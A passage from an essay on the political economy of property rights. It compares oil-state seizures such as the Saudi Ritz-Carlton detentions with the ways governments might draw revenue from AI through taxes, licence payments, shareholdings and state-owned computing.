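At the high price, a tax of 80 per cent of profits would give the government 80, more than the 70 it could earn by seizing the field and running it itself, and would leave the company 20. Guriev and his co-authors argue that neither side can rely on such a bargain. The company cannot guarantee that it will pay high taxes when prices rise, since it may be able to hide its profits, and the government cannot guarantee that it will not seize the field anyway.

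In their VoxEU summary, they report that the result for institutions holds whether they measure institutions by limits on the head of government or by the level of democracy. It also holds when they compare each country only with itself. A country was more likely to seize oil in years when its institutions were weaker. This fits North and Weingast's emphasis on institutions that stop a ruler from breaking his word.

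The result for prices is harder to interpret, because every country faces much the same world oil price. Prices rose in the 1970s, when many former colonies and client states were also asserting control over their resources and copying one another. Comparing a country with itself over time does not separate the effect of the price from the effect of this political movement.

Charles I took the merchants' bullion because he was short of money, while oil governments tended to nationalise when their most valuable industry was booming. In the simple model of the ruler's choice, a high oil price raises S, the gain from seizure. Oilfields are also unusually exposed to seizure, because a company cannot move a well once it has drilled it. The finding is therefore little evidence of how safe a shop or a family house is in the same country.

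Elected governments have seized oil too. In 2007 Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, forced foreign companies to hand over majority stakes in several large projects. ConocoPhillips refused the new terms and lost its investment. An international tribunal awarded it about $8.7 billion in 2019, but the company had to pursue Venezuelan assets abroad to collect.

### Saudi taxes without a vote

Saudi Arabia now taxes its people much more than it used to. Figures in *مستويات قياسية للإيرادات غير النفطية تعيد هيكلة دخل السعودية* (2026), an article in the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, show how far the government has moved away from relying only on oil revenue.

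| Year | Oil's share of government revenue | Other income's share of revenue | Share of spending that other income covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 93% | 7% | 10% |
| 2015 | 73% | 27% | 17% |
| 2026 | 55% | 45% | 37% |

Oil still supplies 55 per cent of Saudi revenue, above Luciani's threshold of 40 per cent. Its share briefly fell below half in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026). Earlier that year, a regional war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil.

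The Saudi budget probably understates the oil money available to the country's rulers. The state and its investment fund own almost all of Aramco, the national oil company, but the budget counts only what Aramco pays to the treasury. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 Aramco's profit rose by 34.2 per cent to 380.6 billion riyals, while the government's oil revenue fell by 1.3 per cent.

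Saudi Arabia collected about 397 billion riyals in taxes in 2026. It plans to spend about 263 billion on the military in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Taxes could therefore pay for the entire military with a third left over, which is more than British taxpayers managed during the Seven Years' War.

Saudi taxpayers have no say in how they are taxed. The country has no elected legislature, and the king appoints its Consultative Assembly, which can only advise him. He introduced value-added tax, a charge on most sales, at 5 per cent in January 2018 and tripled it to 15 per cent in July 2020, after oil prices collapsed. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired the cabinet meeting that approved the 2027 budget, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027* (2026).

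The terminable share of Saudi revenue is therefore zero, compared with 7 per cent under James II, although almost half of Saudi revenue does not come from oil. Saudi value-added tax is independent revenue, like the taxes James held for life.

Saudi Arabia's value-added tax does not fit rentier theory well, since the theory suggests that people who start paying taxes will demand a say in government. When Saudis complained about the cost of living in 2018, the king gave state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month for a year, but he did not offer them a vote. A few years may be too short to test the theory, and people may protest little partly because the tax is hidden in prices, as the excise on beer was. Taxes on goods and services, which brought in 302 billion riyals in 2026, also include fees on foreign workers, who are in an even weaker position to demand political rights.

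Lenders have more leverage because the government has to borrow to cover its deficits. It expected a deficit of 245 billion riyals in 2026. Its finance minister said that about 90 per cent of its debt carried a fixed rate, and that it had borrowed more than half of the total at under 3 per cent. The government has continued to pay its bondholders, who could refuse to buy the next bond, but it treated some of the country's richest families very differently.

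### The detentions at the Ritz-Carlton

On 4 November 2017 King Salman created an anti-corruption committee headed by the crown prince, and the authorities began arresting princes, ministers and businessmen. The committee's other members included the attorney general and the head of state security, but the summary of the royal order in Lexis' *Saudi Arabia* mentions no judge. The committee could issue arrest warrants, ban people from travelling and freeze their accounts. Within a day the information ministry announced that the state would take ownership of any property connected with the corruption cases, Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's new anti-corruption committee extends draconian royal powers* reported.

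The authorities held many of the detainees at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Two weeks earlier, more than 3,000 officials and business leaders had attended a conference there promoting investment in the kingdom, according to Reuters' *Saudi economy vulnerable as corruption probe hits business old guard* (2017). The detainees included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, an investor with holdings around the world, and Bakr Binladin, who chaired one of the country's largest construction groups.

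The government gave its version in January 2019, in *A Statement by the Royal Court* (Royal Embassy of Saudi Arabia, 2019). It said that the committee had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses. Of these, 87 had confessed and agreed to settlements. The public prosecutor had refused to settle with another 56 because they already faced criminal charges, and eight more had rejected a settlement and would face the prosecutor. The government said the state had recovered more than 400 billion riyals, about $107 billion, in "real estate, companies, cash, and other assets".

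If the whole 400 billion riyals came from the 87 people who settled, they gave up an average of 4.6 billion each. The total is slightly more than the government collected in taxes in 2026. Nobody outside the government can check the total, because the settlements were secret and the statement named no one, as Reuters' *Over $106b recovered in anti-corruption drive* (2019) noted. Land and private companies are also hard to value, so the treasury may have gained much less than 400 billion in money it could spend.

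Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2019) disputes the official account. It says the authorities made detainees hand over assets in return for their freedom, outside any legal procedure, and still held several people without charge 15 months later. It also cites a New York Times report that 17 detainees needed hospital treatment for physical abuse and that one, Major General Ali al-Qahtani, died in custody. A settlement signed in detention, with no court to appeal to, is poor evidence of guilt or consent, even if every confession was true.

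Some of the money may well have belonged to the public. Many Saudi fortunes came from government contracts. In Martin (2026), *Saudi Arabia ramps up anti-corruption drive*, the Princeton historian Bernard Haykel calls the old system "totally corrupt", and Michael Ratney, a former American ambassador, describes the arrests as part of the crown prince's effort to take control of the country. Both accounts could be right. Open trials would have shown which assets the detainees had stolen and which they had earned, but the government held none.

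The simple model suggests why the threat of lost taxes could not have protected these owners. With S at 400 billion riyals and d at 0.8, owners would have had to withhold 100 billion a year in taxes to make seizure unprofitable. Saudi nationals pay no income tax on their wages, and Saudi-owned businesses mostly pay zakat, a religious levy, instead of profits tax. In 2026 zakat and other minor taxes brought in only 39 billion nationwide. Owners could have done more harm by moving their money abroad, but the committee had the power to freeze their accounts and stop them from leaving the country.

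Independent revenue was only one of the causes. Oil had fallen from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and the Saudi government had run large deficits ever since. Like the early Stuarts, it was short of money when it took its subjects' wealth, but it could borrow cheaply, as the Stuarts could not, so it did not have to take it. A power struggle within the royal family explains the choice of targets better than a shortage of money does, since the detainees included Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, a son of the previous king who commanded the National Guard.

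### What happened to investment

The crown prince wanted private investors to help the country rely less on oil, and the arrests could have seriously harmed this plan. Shares in companies directly involved in the purge fell sharply afterwards, while shares in other companies rose. Investors seem to have feared for particular owners rather than for Saudi property in general.

Foreign direct investment, in which foreigners buy or build businesses, followed a similar pattern over the longer term. It fell from $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, according to United Nations figures published in 2018. The arrests came in November, so they can explain little of that fall. Inflows reached a record 159.1 billion riyals in 2025, according to official statistics reported in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تجذب استثمارا أجنبيا مباشرا قياسيا العام الماضي بـ 159 مليار ريال* (2026).

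The record is less impressive after subtracting the money that foreign investors took out, which almost doubled. Net investment was 81.4 billion riyals, or about $21.7 billion, only 1.7 per cent more than in 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Rises to 13th Globally in Foreign Direct Investment Rankings* (2026) reports a much higher United Nations figure of $32.6 billion, up 53 per cent. On either measure foreigners invested far more than in 2017, so the arrests evidently did not drive them away permanently.

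High investment is weak evidence that Saudis themselves felt safe. The government had detained local families, whereas a foreign company had the protection of a contract, a home government and lawyers in London. The investment may also reflect the state's own spending, since many foreigners came to work on projects the state was paying for.

The campaign against corruption has continued and become more routine. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2020) reported new mass arrests a year after the government declared the first campaign over. According to figures Martin cites, the anti-corruption agency carried out a record of more than 4,800 investigations in 2025 and made 1,504 arrests. He thinks most of its current targets are ordinary bureaucrats who pose no threat to the crown prince. But the authorities still rarely publish the charges or the terms of settlements, and Haykel says some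 officials are now afraid to approve any large contract in case they are investigated later.

### Norway and the United Arab Emirates

Norway had an elected parliament from 1814 and a supreme court from 1815, and its constitution required full compensation for property the state took. Companies first found a major oilfield off its coast in 1969. The government raised taxes on them sharply when prices rose in the 1970s, and today it takes 78 per cent of their profits. Parliament enacted these taxes, and the companies have kept drilling.

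Norway puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and parliament decides each year how much the government may withdraw. Because parliament can withhold the money, it is not independent revenue for the government. Norwegians also pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, so the government depends on taxpayers as well. Norway shows how institutions can keep oil income under control, but it had those institutions long before it had the oil. Van der Ploeg's survey for economists, *Natural resources* (2011), gives several competing explanations of why countries such as Norway and Botswana have done well when many others have not.

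Investors with access to courts can still lose. In 2013 Norway's oil ministry cut the charges for future use of the country's offshore gas pipelines by about 90 per cent. Investors who had recently bought shares in the pipelines, including foreign pension funds and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 2018. Unlike the men held in the Ritz-Carlton, they had a public hearing and were not detained while they argued their case.

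The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is closer to Saudi Arabia in its politics and to Norway in its treatment of foreign investors. Hereditary rulers govern its seven emirates, and its national council only advises them. The UAE does not tax wages, charges value-added tax at 5 per cent, and had no general tax on company profits until 2023, when it introduced one of 9 per cent. Yet very large numbers of foreigners have bought property and set up businesses there.

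Part of the explanation is that Dubai, unlike Abu Dhabi, has little oil left. It lives on trade, tourism, finance and property, and its government earns money from fees and from the companies it owns. If foreigners left, Dubai would lose most of its economy. Its ruler therefore depends on them, much as Kuwait's ruler depended on pearl merchants who could sail away. This dependence comes from people's freedom to leave and doesn't require a vote on taxes. It protects people who can move or whom the ruler hopes to attract. Migrant labourers, who are easy to replace, have had far more trouble collecting their wages.

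Dubai also offers investors courts that resemble foreign ones. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district founded in 2004, has its own commercial law and English-speaking courts that have employed retired judges from Britain and other common-law countries. In November 2009 Dubai World, a state-owned conglomerate, asked its creditors to let it postpone repaying about $26 billion. The next month the ruler created a special tribunal of judges from these courts to hear claims against the company, and most creditors agreed to new terms in 2010.

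But the ruler created these courts by decree and can change them the same way. In 2021 a decree abolished the arbitration body that the financial centre shared with a London institution and transferred its work to another Dubai centre. Companies whose contracts named the abolished body had no warning. Tribunals outside the country are harder for him to control. Investment treaties let many foreign companies take a government to an international tribunal, and Gulf states own so much abroad that a successful claimant might find assets to seize. A citizen generally cannot use such a treaty against his own government, so these treaties would have been little help to most of the Saudis detained in 2017.

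The UAE's political friendships can also limit the protection it offers. During the Saudi arrests, the central banks of the UAE and Kuwait issued notices about certain Saudi account holders in cooperation with the Saudi authorities, according to the Gulf research institute AGSI. A Saudi businessman who had moved his savings to Dubai for safety was relying on its ruler's wish to attract his money, but this mattered less to the ruler once his most important ally asked for help.

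## What governments live on now, and how AI could pay them

In the year to June 2026 the United States government got about 85 per cent of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls. Its finances matter most for any future AI revenue, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

### Wages, profits and tariffs

The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) breaks down federal receipts for those twelve months.

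| Source | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,792 | 51.9% |
| Payroll taxes for Social Security and similar programmes | 1,783 | 33.1% |
| Corporate income tax | 365 | 6.8% |
| Customs duties | 250 | 4.6% |
| Everything else, including excises | 188 | 3.5% |

People also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of small firms, so the first two rows overstate what comes from wages. The tax that employers withhold from pay is a better guide. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) estimates that it came to $2,506 billion of the $3,655 billion in federal receipts between October 2025 and May 2026, or 69 per cent.

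Taxes on profits bring in much less, and their share is falling. Corporate tax receipts dropped by 24 per cent in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to July 2026). The American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit (Lack of) Progress Report* (2026) attributes this to a 2025 tax law that gave companies larger deductions, including for some kinds of investment. Federal excise taxes raised $85 billion over the same ten months, about 2 per cent of receipts. Most other rich countries rely far more on taxing consumption, through value-added tax.

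Tariffs briefly looked like a larger source of revenue. President Trump imposed many of them in 2025 without a vote in Congress, under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, but in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law gave him no such power. According to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), the government refunded $145 billion to importers during the fiscal year and kept about $173 billion in tariff income, 3 per cent of its receipts. Charles I also collected duties that Parliament had not voted, but no court could make him return the money to the merchants who had paid.

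### The yearly borrowing

The US federal government spent $7.40 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year and collected $5.40 trillion. It borrowed nearly all the rest, about 27 per cent of its spending. Britain borrowed a larger share, between two-fifths and half, of what it spent in the Seven Years' War. In October 2026, the first month of the new fiscal year, the US deficit was an estimated $409 billion, $125 billion more than a year earlier, according to *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026).

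By the end of September the U.S. government owed $32.3 trillion to lenders outside the government, roughly the country's yearly output, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). Interest for the year cost $1.1 trillion, a fifth of revenue. That burden is heavy, but Britain's was heavier after 1763, when interest took a little under half of its revenue.

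Foreigners held $9.24 trillion of the debt in September 2026, according to Treasury figures reported in Yicai Global's *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level* (2026). That is about 29 per cent, nearly twice the share of Britain's long-term debt that foreigners held during the Seven Years' War. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimates that private investors own 58 per cent of the foreign holdings and governments own the rest. The other lenders are American. They include the Federal Reserve (the central bank), investment and pension funds, banks, insurers, and state and local governments, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation.

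No single lender seems able to cut the U.S. government off. China reduced its holdings of Treasury securities by nearly a quarter, from $731 billion in June 2025 to $564 billion in September 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*. Meanwhile, the government went on borrowing about $2 trillion a year. Domestic investment funds are now the largest buyers at the Treasury's auctions, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing office. But lenders can still demand higher interest rates. Brookings' *Who's buying U.S. Treasury debt and why* warns that private foreign investors are more easily frightened than the central banks they are replacing. The Federal Reserve, however, can create money to buy bonds, and it doubled its holdings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

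Congress controls this money mainly by deciding what the government may spend. The income tax has no expiry date, unlike the customs grants that Parliament gave William III, so it continues even if Congress passes no budget. But officials may not withdraw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. Standing laws appropriate the money for roughly three-quarters of spending, including interest and Social Security. Congress approves the rest, including soldiers' pay, each year, and the next deadline is 11 December 2026. It also limits total federal debt, so it can block new loans, much as Parliament could from 1693.

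### Where the AI profits are

The federal accounts have no separate line for AI. Part of what the industry pays is counted in the income tax, through its engineers' high salaries and its investors' capital gains. The industry's company profits are concentrated among the firms that sell equipment. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Anthropic, which develops AI models and rents much of its computing power, had an operating loss of $567 million on quarterly revenue of $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

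If Nvidia paid the full federal rate of 21 per cent on all its worldwide profits, its after-tax profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter would imply a pre-tax profit of $82.7 billion (65.3 ÷ 0.79) and a tax bill of $17.4 billion. That is about $69 billion a year, or 1.3 per cent of federal receipts. The true figure is lower, because other countries tax some of the profit and the United States taxes some export income at a reduced rate.

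Much of Nvidia's income is an expense for other companies. Firms that buy chips for data centres can usually deduct the whole cost at once, so the building boom lowers their tax bills now and should raise them later, if the investment pays off. Anthropic can deduct its losses from future profits. The small amount of tax that AI brings in today is therefore a poor guide to what a mature industry might pay.

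A government that wanted more revenue from AI could tax the profits from AI or its use, charge for permission to export chips, own shares in AI companies, or own the computers AI runs on.

### Taxes on profits or use

A tax on AI needs a vote in Congress, and the bill has to start in the House of Representatives. Ending a tax is harder than refusing one, because the president can veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. An AI tax without an expiry date could therefore keep funding the administration of a president whom most members of Congress opposed, though Congress would still control most of the spending. The companies could cut off the revenue only by earning less or moving their profits abroad.

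Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask what governments should tax if machines can do nearly all economically valuable work. In the first stage they consider, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wages shrink as a tax base, so governments may have to tax consumption instead. Economists usually worry that consumption taxes discourage work by reducing what a day's pay buys. This matters much less when few people work for a living, so a government has more freedom to tax some goods more heavily than others, as Parliament did with beer and tea.

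They derive a ceiling on what taxes on labour can raise, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce:

highest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1−α) ÷ (1 + ε(1−α)).

Here α is capital owners' share of national income, and ε measures how much taxable earnings shrink as taxes rise. With ε set at 1 for illustration, the ceiling falls as follows.

| Share of income going to capital (α) | Ceiling on labour taxes, as a share of GDP |
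|---|---|
| 40% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 4.8% |

Federal revenue was an estimated 16.7 per cent of GDP in the 2026 fiscal year. If capital took 80 per cent of income, the highest workable tax on labour could barely replace that revenue, leaving nothing for states and cities. Capital's share in the United States is now closer to 40 per cent, so the problem is still distant unless AI changes the economy very quickly.

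In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Human consumption is then too small a part of the economy to tax. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing the AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake, because whatever the government takes this year cannot grow and produce more next year.

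Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems are worth 100 and grow by 20 per cent each year, and that the government then takes a fixed share of their value. A 10 per cent share raises 12 in the first year, and a 5 per cent share raises 6. But after tax the systems grow by 14 per cent a year at the lower rate and 8 per cent at the higher one, so from the fourteenth year the lower rate raises more each year. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate therefore depends on how much people care about the distant future. Their model gives the best rate for a government that is able to collect the tax. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.

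### The token tax

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax for the first stage. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and many companies charge customers by the token. The tax would be a surcharge on that bill. At 10 per cent, the government would collect 10 cents on every $1 a customer spent. Only final consumers would pay, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without their own AI companies could also collect revenue.

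To collect the tax, the company that runs the data centre would check how many tokens a model had processed, rather like an excise officer measuring a brewer's vats of beer. It would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the system from inside. Rates would vary between models and languages, because the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another.

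The analogy also suggests that collusion could weaken the proposal. The excise service guarded against collusion between officers and brewers, but data-centre companies are often investors in the AI companies, and sometimes the two are the same firm. The proposal would put the same duties on a combined firm, which would then measure its own taxable activity. The proposal also lists models that people run on their own machines as an unsolved problem. These would be like the beer that rich families brewed at home and drank untaxed.

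Some of the proposed auditing may be unnecessary. In the misreporting that Irwin and colleagues describe, companies overstate token counts to charge customers more, which would also increase the tax under a percentage surcharge. A government could tax the invoices, as it does with other sales. Token counts would matter more if the government taxed each token at a fixed amount, or if companies gave AI away or charged a flat monthly fee.

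The tax would raise little now. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year. A 10 per cent surcharge on all of it would raise $6.8 billion, about an eighth of 1 per cent of federal receipts, and the exemption for business customers would remove much of that.

### Payments for export licences

American companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to China, and the president's officials decide whether to grant it. In August 2025 Nvidia and a rival, AMD, agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips in return for licences. Congress did not vote on the arrangement. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

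The legal basis was weak, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export licence applications. But the companies best placed to challenge the arrangement had little reason to sue, because they wanted the licences.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 per cent. The next month he turned the charge into a tariff on such chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to other countries. He imposed it under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on grounds of national security, so Congress did not vote on the charge itself. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling concerned a different law and did not affect this one.

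China has been more able than Congress to stop this revenue. Its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, the chip covered by the first deal, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter to October 2025. A 15 per cent share of that is about $7.5 million. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had earned nothing yet from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Congress could ban the charge or the sales, but it would probably have to override a veto.

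These payments resemble the impositions of James I, who also charged for trade without a new grant from his legislature. But customs and impositions supplied over 40 per cent of James's income in 1617, while the chip charges had brought in almost nothing by early 2026.

### Public shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of Intel, a chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid with money that Congress had already provided for grants to Intel and for a programme to make secure chips. Congress had not voted for the purchase of shares, and the purchase meant that Intel's existing owners would have to share future profits with the government.

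By January 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth more than twice what it had paid. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government can get cash from the shares only by selling them. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, giving up much of its power to demand a dividend. The proceeds of a sale should go to the Treasury, and officials would normally need an appropriation to spend the money.

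Larger stakes in more profitable companies could bring in billions of dollars, but this would still be a small share of government revenue. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia makes about $261 billion a year in profit. If the government owned a tenth of the company and Nvidia paid out all its profit, the government would receive $26 billion a year, or half of 1 per cent of government revenue.

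Gulf states have gone further. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala helped to found in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's state fund bought a stake in Anthropic in 2025. The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Qatar can decide what to do with the returns without a vote in an elected legislature. Norway's oil fund owns more than 1 per cent of Nvidia, but parliament controls withdrawals from the fund, so the dividends are not independent revenue for the government, as they would be in Abu Dhabi.

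For now, money flows mostly from the Gulf to the AI companies. Gulf funds are using oil revenue to buy a claim on future AI profits, and they will earn a return only if the companies eventually pay dividends or the funds sell their stakes at a good price.

### State-owned computing

A government can also own the data centres and rent them out, or sell AI services that run on them. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched the company Humain in May 2025 to do both. That November, Humain announced plans for a large data centre in the kingdom for xAI. In the UAE, the technology group G42 is building a data-centre campus with OpenAI as its first major customer, although G42 has both state and private shareholders.

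The rulers can build all of this and keep what it earns without an assembly's consent, but they need chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, and it could refuse to authorise more. Customers can also leave, since a company that rents computing in Riyadh can usually rent it elsewhere. A state that lives on computing could therefore lose its income much faster than one that lives on oil, unless it made its own chips and had few competitors.

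In the United States, Congress would have to pay for such data centres, and the agency that ran them could keep the rent only if a law allowed it. The government already owns powerful supercomputers, but it uses them mainly for research and weapons work. In 2025 the Department of Energy instead offered private companies land at several of its sites for AI data centres. The state would earn rent from this land, much as medieval kings did from their estates, but the rent is likely to be small compared with the tenants' profits.

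### The gift towards soldiers' pay

The four routes would bring money in, but a president would still need an appropriation to spend most of it. A donation in October 2025 tested that rule where it matters most, on military pay. Much of the federal government had shut down on 1 October because Congress had failed to agree on funding. On 23 October Trump announced that a friend had given $130 million towards the troops' pay. The New York Times identified the donor as Timothy Mellon, heir to a banking fortune.

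The donation was tiny compared with the payroll. The Pentagon spent about $6.5 billion on mid-month pay and $5.3 billion on end-of-month pay, $11.8 billion in all. The donation was 1.1 per cent of that, enough to cover the payroll for about eight hours, and came to $100 for each of the 1.3 million people on active duty.

The administration covered the rest with money that Congress had voted for other military purposes, mainly research, equipment and housing. This was a far more important departure from Congress's control than the gift, because it paid the whole force. It was also temporary, because Congress had already fixed the size of those funds. The shutdown ended on 12 November, when Congress passed a new funding law.

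The Pentagon accepted the gift under its "general gift acceptance authority", a law that lets it accept and spend money given for the benefit of a school, hospital, museum or "other institution or organization" under its control. It interpreted this to cover the armed forces' payroll. Critics pointed to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The Pentagon could answer that Congress had authorised it to spend gifts, but it is doubtful that a law listing institutions such as libraries and cemeteries extends to military pay.

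If the Pentagon's reading is correct, the gift was small only because of the donor's means and generosity, since the law sets no maximum. Nvidia's profit for one quarter would cover five and a half months of payroll at October's level. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years at a time, a rule its drafters took from the English practice of voting the army's funds for short periods. That rule would not restrict a donor, because it applies only to appropriations. Congress could amend the gift law to extend a limit to donors, but the president could veto the amendment.

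## Would AI revenue free a state from its property holders?

Governments still get too little revenue from AI for anyone to observe how it affects the security of property. Two works from 2025 instead draw on the example of oil states to argue that a government living on AI revenue would have less reason to look after its people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments relied on people to pay taxes, run offices and fight, which gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. This reliance may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. If AI does most of the work, governments will draw much of their revenue from AI companies' profits, and machines may also replace soldiers who could have refused an order. Governments would then lose much less by ignoring their citizens.

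Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would not restore their influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would rely on the state for money when it no longer depended on them. They think this could happen without anyone planning it, because competing governments will each adopt AI to keep up.

Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money or could threaten those in power. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools because educated workers earn more, but it loses that gain if it taxes AI companies instead. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

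They suggest watching where government revenue comes from. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They write that the curse will be taking hold when budgets look more like Norway's, with about 30 per cent of revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia's, with 75 per cent by their figures. This is a poor test, because they also present Norway as a country that escaped the curse.

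Drago and Laine also quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned about the same resource income per head between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Resource income evidently leaves rulers a good deal of choice.

### From citizens to owners

Neither work is meant to show that governments would seize property. People can lose their influence over a government and still keep their houses, so the argument needs another step. Drago and Laine supply part of it when they say that states provide courts that protect property, along with schools and roads, because these raise the output that states can tax.

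A state that taxes ordinary business therefore has two financial reasons to respect an owner's rights. The owner could withhold his taxes, and he could stop investing, which would reduce taxes later. In the simple model of the ruler's choice, both losses are part of L, the amount the ruler loses each year after a seizure. If AI shrinks the ordinary economy, L falls, but S, the ruler's one-off gain from the seizure, may not, because a plot of land is still worth taking when its owner no longer earns a taxable wage.

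Unlike silver or oil, AI could reduce the revenue that taxpayers can withhold even if the government does not choose to tax them less, because it could displace the wages and small-business profits that governments now tax. In Castile, silver reduced what taxpayers could withhold only if the king chose to tax them less.

But private owners may also hold the AI, and a state that ruined them would lose its new income. As an illustration, if d, the weight the ruler puts on next year, is 0.8, his total future loss is 4L.

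| Owners | S | L | 4L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary owners before AI | 10 | 3 | 12 | Property is safe |
| Ordinary owners after AI | 10 | 1 | 4 | The ruler seizes |
| AI companies | 40 | 15 | 60 | Property is safe |

Some owners outside the AI industry might do well too. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever, because AI needs sites and electricity, while cafés lose their customers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay reworked for their series, predicts that AI able to replace human labour will make factories and data centres more important relative to people, and entrench those who already hold power. If so, many owners would gain influence as wage earners lost it.

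Owners can also lose their wealth while keeping every legal right. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which large-scale production is cheaper and therefore needs a mass market. Automation that impoverishes most customers can then hurt the owners of capital as well as workers. A shareholder in an idle factory still owns it, and the dependence argument does not apply to his loss because nobody has seized anything.

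### AI companies as the new taxpayers

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) deliberately follows a worst case to describe how AI companies might gain a hold over government. In this scenario, the government needs growth to pay for pensions and fears falling behind China, so it relaxes regulation for AI companies and helps finance them. The companies grow and buy up energy suppliers and chipmakers. Meanwhile, displaced workers pay less income tax and claim more benefits. To pay its bills, the government has to "strike a deal" with the companies to tax profits and capital instead, and the companies gain a say in how it spends the money.

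Parliament made a similar bargain with William III. AI companies might be able to press harder than Parliament did, because they could withhold AI as well as money. Carvalho compares such a refusal to a national strike. The dependence argument would still hold in this world, but the state's dependence would protect a much smaller group.

Other owners might then need protection from the companies as much as from the state. Carvalho describes a firm that has cut its workforce and reorganised itself around a supplier's AI. Suppose it earns 100 a year before paying for the AI, and would earn 40 if it switched to an inferior system. The supplier can charge almost 60 before the firm gains by switching. The firm's owner keeps his business but loses most of the profit, much as English soap makers lost the value of their investments when the Stuarts sold monopolies. Competition between suppliers would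 prevent this, and Carvalho thinks such competition became more likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open model in January 2025.

He expects some rich families to convert their factories to make robots that grow their food and do their housework. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI owners would be indispensable taxpayers. A car factory's sales and wages generate several taxes, but a robot working for its owner generates no sale to tax. If these owners paid no tax, they could not put pressure on the state by threatening to withhold it.

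AI companies might also need the ruler more than he needs them. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, points to China, where a close ally of Xi Jinping leads the commission that oversees the sector. The state has promoted AI companies that share Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. New elites who owe their success to the leader could help him do without older ones, although Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this has gone. The taxes these new elites pay would give them little leverage if the ruler could easily replace them with other loyal businessmen.

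Most governments may never receive much AI revenue. An AI company can hold its software rights in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries to use them, which moves profits out of the countries where its customers live. Carvalho expects countries without their own advanced AI to lose income tax revenue and struggle to replace it. They would depend more on their remaining taxpayers, but they would also be short of money, as the early Stuarts were.

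### Would shares and deeds still count?

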